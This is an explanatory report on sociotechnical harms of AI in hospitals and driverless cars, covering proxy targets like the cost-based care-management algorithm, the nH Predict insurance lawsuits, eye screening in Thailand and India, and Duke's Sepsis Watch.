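# Sociotechnical challenges of deploying AI in transport and healthcare

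## What it means for harm to be sociotechnical

Hospitals and car companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for decisions that can injure people. Hospitals often use it for clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians a risk score, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. On the road, it drives cars, sometimes with a human driver watching and sometimes with nobody at the wheel. Whether anyone gets hurt depends partly on how good the software is, but also on staffing, street layout, purchasing contracts, training, other drivers and the law. Researchers use the term sociotechnical system for people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone. A harm is sociotechnical when explaining it requires looking at the whole system rather than only the technology.

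A hypothetical hospital buys software that estimates each patient's risk of kidney failure over the next two days. The software meets the accuracy standard in the contract. One evening it correctly gives a patient a high score and alerts the doctor who admitted her, but that doctor went off duty an hour earlier. The night team never sees the alert and keeps giving her a drug that damages the kidneys. By morning she needs dialysis.

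In a hypothetical case, a driverless car rounds a bend and meets a fallen branch. Its designers specified that it must stop whenever it cannot confirm a clear path, so it stops and turns on its hazard lights. Drivers coming up behind cannot see past the bend, and they pull into the oncoming lane to get by. The company needs forty minutes to send someone, and although nobody crashes in that time, somebody easily could have.

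In both cases, a programmer could change the software so that the alert goes to whoever is on duty and the car backs up to a straighter stretch of road. But no test of the model alone would have shown that either change was necessary, because the need for them comes from the hospital's rota and the shape of the road.

### From coal faces to machine learning

The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining after the Second World War, when the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations studied mines where new machinery had failed to raise output as expected. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf recount how the Institute's researchers came to treat the machinery and the miners' social organisation as a single unit, which they called a "socio-technical system". Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace the approach to the Institute's first mining study, from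 1951.

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues describe a later comparison of two coal faces at neighbouring pits, which worked the same seam with the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed one team, shared their pay equally and rotated through tasks and shifts. After adjusting for geology and haulage, the researchers found that the single team reached 95% of the output they judged possible, compared with 78% for the divided workforce. The single team lost 3.2% of possible shifts to absence after accidents, and the divided workforce lost 6.8%.

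The explanation lay in what each group had reason to care about. Men paid by the ton of coal they filled worried little about how their roof supports would affect the next shift. On the divided face, work that one group made for another took up a quarter of all working time. The researchers had only one pair of faces, and they claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. The accident figure also measures lost shifts rather than injuries, and men under strain may stay off work longer. Still, both faces used the same cutting technology, so it cannot account for the gap.

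Engineers reached a similar view by studying accidents in aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen treated safety as a problem of control that runs from the operator up through the company to the legislator, and described how pressure to reduce costs and workload moves everyday practice towards the edge of what is safe. Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, made system safety into a discipline for software-heavy machines, with its own method of hazard analysis. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, so the car behind the bend is in a hazardous state even if no one hits it.

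*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A part is reliable in this sense if it does what its specification requires, so a reliable part can still carry out a dangerous instruction every time. An unreliable part can be harmless if its failures leave the system in a safe state, as when a lift's motor often cuts out but its brakes then always clamp.

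In machine learning, the sociotechnical view gained ground through research on fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) described five "traps" for designers who consider only a model's inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. One is the framing trap, which means modelling too little of the system. Their example is a tool that scores defendants before trial. Its developer may guarantee that racial disparity stays below some limit if courts use the recommended thresholds. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, and some may depart from them in biased ways. The guarantee therefore covers the tool's scores but not the judge's decision on detention, which is what matters to the defendant.

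Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool into a setting where its assumptions no longer hold, and into the formalism trap when they take a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a contested idea such as fairness. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) defines the other two. The ripple effect trap is a failure to understand how a technology changes the social system it enters, and the solutionism trap is the belief that technical solutions alone can solve complex social problems. Selbst and colleagues wrote about justice, not physical injury, but a doctor can ignore an alert just as a judge can ignore a score.

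A team at Google DeepMind turned the same outlook into a scheme for testing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed three layers of evaluation, each of which adds context:

- Capability: what the system and its technical parts do in isolation. For misinformation, this means how often the system produces false statements.
- Human interaction: what happens when people use it. Whether a false statement deceives anyone depends on who reads it, where, and whether the application labels it.
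- Systemic impact: what happens to the wider structures around it, such as trust in shared media, which depends in turn on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative sources exist.

Weidinger and colleagues designed the scheme for systems that generate text, images and sound, but it fits the kidney software well. The capability layer covers how well the score ranks patients. The human interaction layer covers whether the right person reads the alert and acts on it. The systemic impact layer covers the whole hospital, including patients who get less attention because staff are answering alerts about others. Weidinger and colleagues call tests of capability critical but insufficient, and they do not rank the layers by importance.

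The word "sociotechnical" has also become fashionable, and people use it more loosely. Chen and Metcalf complain that policy documents often leave it undefined and that some technologists use it to dismiss social difficulties as somebody else's job. They use it for a way of observing how technologies work in context, not as a synonym for "messy" or "ethical".

### How a risk score becomes an action

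Clinical decision support software usually reads data from the patient's record, calculates a score, and sends an alert if the score passes a threshold that the hospital or the vendor has chosen. A clinician may then read the alert, judge it, and act, such as by ordering a test or stopping a drug. The patient benefits only if the clinician acts in time and the action helps.

Developers mostly report the quality of the first step. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a ward, 50 of them develop kidney failure, and the alerts fall as follows (the counts are invented):

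| | Kidney failure | No kidney failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 760 out of 950, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 40 out of 230, or about 17%. So although the model is right about 80% of both sick and well people, roughly five in six of its alerts are false alarms.

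The cause is the rarity of the condition. If *p* is the share of patients who have the outcome,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

In a unit where 200 of every 1,000 patients develop kidney failure, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 50%. Nothing in the model has changed. (In practice sensitivity and specificity often shift between places too, which makes matters harder.)

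Developers most often quote AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient who has the outcome a higher score than a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so a ward cannot tell from it how many alerts to expect at the threshold it picks. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score, which would turn a stated risk of 40% into 20%, would not change it.

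### How a driverless car handles a trip

A driverless car uses cameras and other sensors to build a picture of its surroundings (perception), works out where to go next (planning), and then steers, accelerates and brakes. When its software cannot determine what to do, the car may request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice or approval but does not steer. If the car cannot continue the trip, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state. As the stop behind the fallen branch shows, the design aims for minimal risk but cannot guarantee it.

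SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0: the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the car controls either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car controls both, and the human must supervise and take over at any moment.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving within stated conditions, and a human must take over when it requests this.
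- Level 4: the system does all the driving within stated conditions and reaches a minimal risk condition without human help.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever a human could.

"Driver assistance" here means Level 2. Automated driving systems, where the driver is not expected to watch, start at Level 3, and driverless taxis are Level 4. The levels describe who does which part of the driving, not how well it is done, so a poor Level 4 car can be more dangerous than a good Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

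### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of sociotechnical harm often run together three claims that need quite different evidence:

- (a) An accurate model is not enough for safety.
- (b) Some harms occur while the model works as specified.
- (c) Safety is not a property of models at all.

Few people dispute that accuracy is not enough, and the arithmetic of false alarms already largely establishes it. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is the "area under the curve" in AUROC), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) hold that good benchmark results are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety on their own. Even researchers who want to build safety into learning algorithms agree that context matters. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, records a consensus that the same action can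 be a nuisance in one place and a catastrophe in another. One of its examples is a robot that spills water in a laboratory or in the home of someone who needs care.

A stronger claim is that harm can occur while everything works as specified. Kroll and colleagues base it on the difference between two engineering checks. Verification asks whether engineers built the system right, and validation asks whether they built the right system. Both concern how components behave under assumed conditions, and neither generally captures what happens when people use the assembled system in the world. Their main example is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, in which, on their account, investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure. The example is imperfect because the reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power when operators inserted them, so a part that met its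 specification was still dangerous. A mid-air collision that Kroll and colleagues also cite is closer to a failure purely in how the parts were arranged, since the dispute there concerned whether pilots had to follow an automatic system's guidance about nearby aircraft or whether a controller could override it.

If a vendor promises only an AUROC of 0.8, its model can work as specified and still miss a dying patient. The narrower the specification, the more harm falls outside it, and the easier it is to call that harm sociotechnical. So it matters who wrote the specification and what they left out. Even one good case proves that sociotechnical harms exist, but collecting striking cases can't show what share of all harm they make up.

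### The argument that safety is not a model property

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for the most far-reaching claim. They start from phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to lure someone to a malicious web page. An email that asks its reader to click a link before a deadline is ordinary. The harmful part is on the linked page, which the language model never receives, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

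Their reasoning applies more widely. Whether an output does harm depends on how it is used. A model often lacks that information because an adversary can withhold it, and further training cannot supply it. A developer who tries to prevent misuse by changing only the model will therefore block some innocent requests and let some harmful ones through. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its outputs, such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites for phishing.

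Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their title in the essay itself. They write that the essay is mainly about misuse and that its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. They accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also set aside overreliance on flawed models for medical advice, where they say studying the models makes sense. Most harm in hospitals and on roads is accidental, so the essay only partly supports applying its title to them. Its point about missing facts still applies, since the kidney software lacked the rota even though nobody had hidden it.

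Others make the claim without that restriction. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) credits Leveson with the principle that safety emerges from the whole system and never belongs to a single component. On this view, much of what AI developers call safety is security, because they enforce boundaries they drew themselves, which is no evidence that risk is acceptable across the deployed system. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that reducing hazards one component at a time may fail to reduce harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina in 2005, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although run-down public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. But levees that held would have kept much of the water out, so the example also suggests that fixing one component can reduce harm.

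Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. For example, a car whose perception software misses pedestrians in dark clothing is more dangerous on every street it uses, and a better model removes that failure on all of them. Rerouting an alert in a hospital, by contrast, fixes the problem only at that hospital. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise separates failures in how a model pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it, and notes that incidents often result from several of these interacting.

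Some of this disagreement is about words. Cullen's point about where to intervene is compatible with Leveson's view that safety emerges from the whole, because better parts still help even when safety depends on how they are put together. What counts as "the model" can also change. If the hospital feeds its rota into the kidney software, a fact about the organisation becomes an input, and a later version of the model may handle it without trouble.

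The remaining question is how much harm changes when only the model improves, and how much it changes when only the model's surroundings improve. The Tavistock researchers came close to the second comparison with their two coal faces. A study of clinical software could make both comparisons by running several models in one hospital and one model in several hospitals, then counting the injured patients.

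## Choosing what the system predicts, and who loses by the choice

The hypothetical kidney software predicts something that a blood test can confirm within two days. Hospitals and insurers often want to know things that nobody records as clearly, such as which patients need more help or how long someone should stay in a nursing home. To train a model, developers have to substitute a column of numbers in a database, called the target or label. If the column holds a measurable quantity in place of what users care about, it is a proxy target.

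Hospitals and insurers keep records mostly for billing and documenting decisions, so the available data are costs, diagnosis codes, lengths of stay and past approvals. All of these depend partly on how ill people were and partly on whether they could get care and what their insurers agreed to pay for. A model trained to predict cost uses both influences because both improve its predictions. Better training makes those predictions more accurate but does not separate illness from access.

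Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali's *ECHO*, a framework for anticipating harm from AI, calls this measurement bias. It occurs when a label or input captures the intended idea poorly, or differently in different groups. *ECHO* distinguishes it from representation bias, where the data include too few people of some kind. The two need different remedies. Adding patients from a neglected group may cure representation bias, but if hospitals spent too little on those patients, the extra records will only teach the model to predict that low spending more precisely.

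### Two equally ill groups

A hypothetical hospital has 20 places in a programme that provides extra nursing. The hospital serves two equally ill groups of 100 patients each. Group A receives all the care it needs, but Group B receives half the care it needs because its members live far from the clinic and cannot easily take time off work.

| | Patients in each group | Yearly cost per patient, group A | Yearly cost per patient, group B |
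|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Moderately ill | 10 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Mildly ill | 80 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The hospital buys a model that predicts next year's cost without error and offers the places to the 20 patients with the highest predictions. All 20 are in group A. Ten of them are only moderately ill, while ten severely ill people in group B fall below the cut-off. The model's AUROC for identifying the 20 costliest patients is 1, and comparing predicted with actual costs will not reveal a fault.

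If *N* is the cost of the care a patient needs and *s* is the share of it that the patient's group receives, the model ranks people by *sN*. A cut-off at cost *c* therefore admits patients for whom

*N* ≥ *c* / *s*.

If group A receives all the care it needs (*s* = 1) and group B receives half (*s* = 0.5), a patient in group B must need twice as much care as one in group A to qualify. Whether anyone loses a place depends on the size of this gap and the number of places. If group B received 70% of the care it needed, its severely ill patients would cost $14,000 each and would get places before group A's moderately ill patients. With 40 places, every severely or moderately ill patient would get one even if group B received only half the care it needed.

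### The care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored roughly 200 million Americans a year.

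A health system wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it, and nobody can observe both. Health systems therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Need has no single measure either, so the product's manufacturer trained its model to predict total medical spending in the coming year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs. The manufacturer deliberately left out race.

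Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to insurance claims, which showed what each patient cost, and to medical records, which showed how ill each patient was. This let them check whether patients with equal scores cost the same and whether they were equally ill.

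Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black and White patients had similar average costs ($35,541 and $34,059), but Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

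Spending explains the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. More of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis, and less from inpatient surgery and visits to specialists. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, competing demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

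Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. They were also sicker on average, so a score that tracked illness would have flagged even more of them. An audit that only compared the two percentages would have missed this and concluded that the software favoured Black patients.

### What a different target changed

The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions.

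A separate experiment shows the effect of relabelling alone. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
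| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the algorithm's target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients. Those patients accounted for less of the spending, which is a disadvantage for anyone who runs the programme to save money. Cost was also a conventional target. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar tools.

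Doctors had a chance to correct the scores, because the hospital also referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who could consider enrolling them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the actual share. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have produced 26.9%.

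After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and training process but had the model predict an index combining cost and health instead of future cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to see the change in a future version of the product, but they tested it on stored records and did not measure whether any patient's health improved.

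Later research has used the case to test ways of catching a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies the AEquity method to the same three candidate targets and reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients is enough to identify the least biased one. Many hospitals could assemble a sample of that size, but they would still need a second candidate target in their records to compare with the first.

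The choice of inputs also matters, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines it in the care-management programmes. In the invented hospital, adding each patient's distance from the clinic would help a model predict cost, because distance explains some of group B's low spending. For the same reason, it would push severely ill people in group B further down the list. A developer who judged inputs by how much they improved cost predictions would keep distance in the model.

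### Predicting length of care for insurers

Patients who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke often need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing facility. Many older Americans rely on a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurer's version of the public Medicare programme, to pay for this care. UnitedHealth, one of the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, which built a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long the care should last. The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and projects a number of days, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

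Patients and their doctors want to know when it will be safe to go home. Records of earlier patients show when they left, which also depends on whether they had help at home and when their insurer stopped paying. Even a perfect estimate of the typical stay would be too short for about half of similar patients. This matters little if staff use the estimate to plan ahead. But Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. Such a target turns the estimate into a limit, and the shortened stays then make the estimate look accurate in the records.

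UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum disputes this. It says that nH Predict supports care and does not decide claims, and that qualified physicians judge medical necessity, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's analysis *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Critics often call the first figure nH Predict's "error rate", but it concerns denials and does not measure how far the tool's projections were from the days patients needed. It also does not show what share of all denials were wrong. If 100,000 patients received denials, 200 would have appealed and 180 would have won, leaving 99,800 denials that nobody re-examined. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong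 denials could be far below 90%. It could also be high, since a frail patient may not appeal even a plainly wrong decision.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using the contractor naviHealth and the software nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer adopted both together, the comparison cannot show how much the software contributed.

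### Where the lawsuits stand

The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. Potter recounts that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The estate and a second family sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The court dismissed some claims because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. ArentFox Schiff explains that these depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The accuracy of the insurer's projections therefore need not decide the case.

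On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over internal analyses of nH Predict, projected savings, and the pay and performance reviews of staff who worked on these claims. The order covers some material from as far back as January 2017, well before the tool came into use, so that the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after.

The plaintiffs have since argued, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that customers overpaid for their plans because they did not know about nH Predict. UnitedHealth wanted to raise the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which broadly prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. On September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed it to do so and asked for proposals to extend the remaining deadlines. Under the court's earlier *Order Amending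 Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had to seek class-action status by December 31, 2026, and the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027.

Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a judge allowed claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gives the parties until April 2027 to finish their written arguments on class-action status. Neither case has gone to trial, so no court has yet found that the tool caused a wrongful denial.

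### When the right target is missing

Relabelling helped in the care-management case because the hospital already had records of chronic conditions, which measure illness better than cost does. But a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so people who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are. A model that predicts diagnoses may therefore repeat some of the error of a model that predicts costs. Laboratory results have the same problem when nobody orders the test.

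A better measure of illness still does not show who would benefit from help. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) draws partly on fieldwork at an English organisation that used machine learning to prevent falls among older people. Staff there tried to work out which services to offer from the factors that weighed most in the predictions. But the developers had selected those factors because they predicted falls, and they were often things that no service could change.

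The people who would notice a poor target may have no power to change it, even where a better one exists. Reinmund and colleagues find that managers far from patients often choose the target early, for aims such as long-term savings. In their child welfare example, case workers may worry about immediate danger while their software predicts the long-term chance that someone will refer the family again. Workers then rely on the score selectively or inconsistently.

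Checking for unequal harm also requires data that may be unlawful or dangerous to collect. Leaving race out of the inputs did not protect Black patients in the care-management case, and Obermeyer and colleagues could find the disparity only because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race. Reinmund and colleagues describe a public health project in India that wanted to find people excluded from care because of their caste. The project could not easily identify them without asking about caste, but recording the answers would have exposed them to misuse of the data.

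## Fitting a tool to the place and the work

Even with a good target, a tool depends on local cameras, laboratories and record-keeping for its inputs, and on local staff to act on its output. Reinmund and colleagues classify sociotechnical challenges, which they define as mismatches between a machine learning tool and the way care professionals work. They count only those that appear once staff are using the tool.

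Between December 2022 and May 2023, Reinmund spent more than 100 hours observing the English fall-prevention organisation and held 53 interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and administrators. The team then reviewed 22 studies that followed machine learning tools in care over time. In five workshops, 15 health and social care practitioners discussed when each problem was most likely to arise, and the team arranged its list of eleven problems accordingly.

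| Stage of care | Challenge | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | Units, formats or recording habits differ from those the model needs |
| | Poor environmental conditions | Lighting, temperature or other physical conditions spoil the data |
| | Data restrictions | Law, ethics or policy keeps useful data out of the model |
| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff know relevant facts that the model lacks |
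| | Mismatched objectives | Staff are deciding something other than what the model predicts |
| | Decision point disconnect | The output does not reach the person making the decision |
| Starting an action | Insufficient causal information | Staff want to know what would help, but the tool only predicts |
| | Value conflicts | Using the tool exposes disagreements about the organisation's values |
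| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | The tool changes who talks to whom and who has authority |
| | Limited understanding | Staff cannot tell how the tool arrives at its output |
| | Additional labour | Staff have to do new work to supply or manage the tool |

The hypothetical kidney alert that went to an off-duty doctor is a decision point disconnect. Reinmund and colleagues give a real example in which software generated patients' medical histories, but doctors rarely saw them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

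Most of the eleven challenges mainly lead staff to use the tool less or rely on it selectively. Patients then lose any benefit it could have brought, which is a different kind of harm from a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis. The framework does not cover how common each challenge is or how many patients it harms.

Reinmund and colleagues describe three ways these problems arise. In one, which they call "determining design", managers, developers and others negotiate what the tool will do. The result depends on their skills, who has the final say and how they have written down the work. The cost-saving targets that distant managers choose arise this way.

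Problems also arise through "grappling with constraints", some of which remain however well the designers understand the work. For instance, a hospital's record systems may not exchange data, and staff could not learn from the fall-prevention model which services would help.

The remaining route, "deviating from scripts", starts after the tool arrives. Staff adapt it, learn tricks from colleagues and change their own routines, often in ways the designers did not foresee. For example, a nurse may give more weight to how a patient looks than to the score.

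### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

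Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and got answers one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but did not know how to judge its severity.

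Google had built software that identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. Beede and colleagues visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the software and interview them. A parallel study measured its performance.

Google designed the software to reject any image below a set quality, because a blurred or dark area can hide signs of disease. But nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images. Clinics also had to upload each image for processing, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

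Under the study's original rules, anyone with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses resented making these referrals when they saw no disease in the image, and some spent time retaking or editing images.

A rejected image doesn't count as a wrong diagnosis, so software can have a high accuracy figure and still leave many patients undiagnosed. Suppose that 100 people with serious eye disease come for screening. The software rejects the images of 20 and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80, a sensitivity of 95%. If all 20 go on to see a specialist who misses nothing, 96 people get a diagnosis. If only half of them go, 86 do. The software performs identically in both cases, but in the second, ten people miss out on a diagnosis because they lack transport, can't afford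 to lose a day's wages or live too far away.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team partly solved the problem without changing the model. Under new rules, eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The software also let nurses identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner, and several nurses hoped it would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

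### What later eye-screening studies found

The software remained accurate in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked its readings, and specificity was about 95% for both. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure includes referrals for eye disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so we cannot tell from it how many people travelled only because their photograph was unreadable.

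Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, audited Google's software after clinics had used it to screen about 600,000 patients. US eye doctors regraded the images from a random sample of these patients. Among readable images from 4,537 patients at 45 sites, the software's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral.

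However, the software classed 20.9% of the images as unreadable, compared with 13.1% for the doctors. The software's rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict quality threshold to keep the diagnoses accurate, and that each institution could in principle choose a different one. Matching the doctors' rate would have removed only a little over a third of the software's rejections. Avoiding the rest would have required better photographs or another way to examine those eyes.

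Other research often leaves out patients whose retinal photographs can't be read. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), a review that pools earlier studies, finds that screening with AI makes patients more likely to take up a referral. But those studies lack data on unreadable images, so nobody can tell how many people dropped out after a failed photograph.

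The success of one product also does not carry over to others. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared several algorithms in India and reported sensitivity from about 60% to 98% and specificity from 14% to 96%. A skilled research optometrist took the photographs used to evaluate the best-performing algorithm, so a busy clinic may get worse results.

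Google has since licensed its model to companies in India and Thailand, which aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. At the Indian rejection rate, more than a million of those screenings would produce no reading.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

The obstacles in Thailand were mostly physical, while those at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina were mostly social. Duke built a tool called Sepsis Watch to catch sepsis early in the emergency department and began using it on November 5, 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which inflammation spreads through the body and organs can fail. Duke Health says the software uses 86 variables and collects new data from patients'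 records every five minutes.

The hospital assigned the alerts to its rapid response nurses, who watched a list of patients on an iPad. When the software rated a patient as high risk, a nurse was to phone that patient's emergency doctor, who would decide on treatment. The choice seemed sensible because emergency doctors had no time to monitor another app, and rapid response nurses already spent their days looking out for patients in trouble.

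But the plan required nurses to prompt senior doctors, which reversed the usual chain of command. The nurses and doctors worked in different parts of the hospital and often did not know each other, according to *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023). Royer (2020), summarizing the research, notes that the nurses also had not seen the patients they were calling about. Some doctors found the calls a nuisance because sepsis seemed minor next to the emergencies in front of them.

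Doctors also asked why the software had flagged a patient, but it gave no reasons. Nurse Dina Sarro told WIRED, in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, that she had no good answer. She and her colleagues began reading each patient's chart before phoning so they could justify the alert medically. They learned which times of day to avoid and how to gauge a doctor's mood. Hao reports that they also decided to discuss several patients in a single daily call, when the doctors were least busy. Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their staff.

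In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins use "repair work" to mean mending the habits, hierarchies and flows of information that a new tool breaks, which somebody has to do before the tool is useful. They argue that this work goes unseen because people credit innovation to those who conceive and build a technology, typically in elite and male-dominated jobs. When nurses calm an irritated doctor, for example, they appear merely to be getting on with their colleagues.

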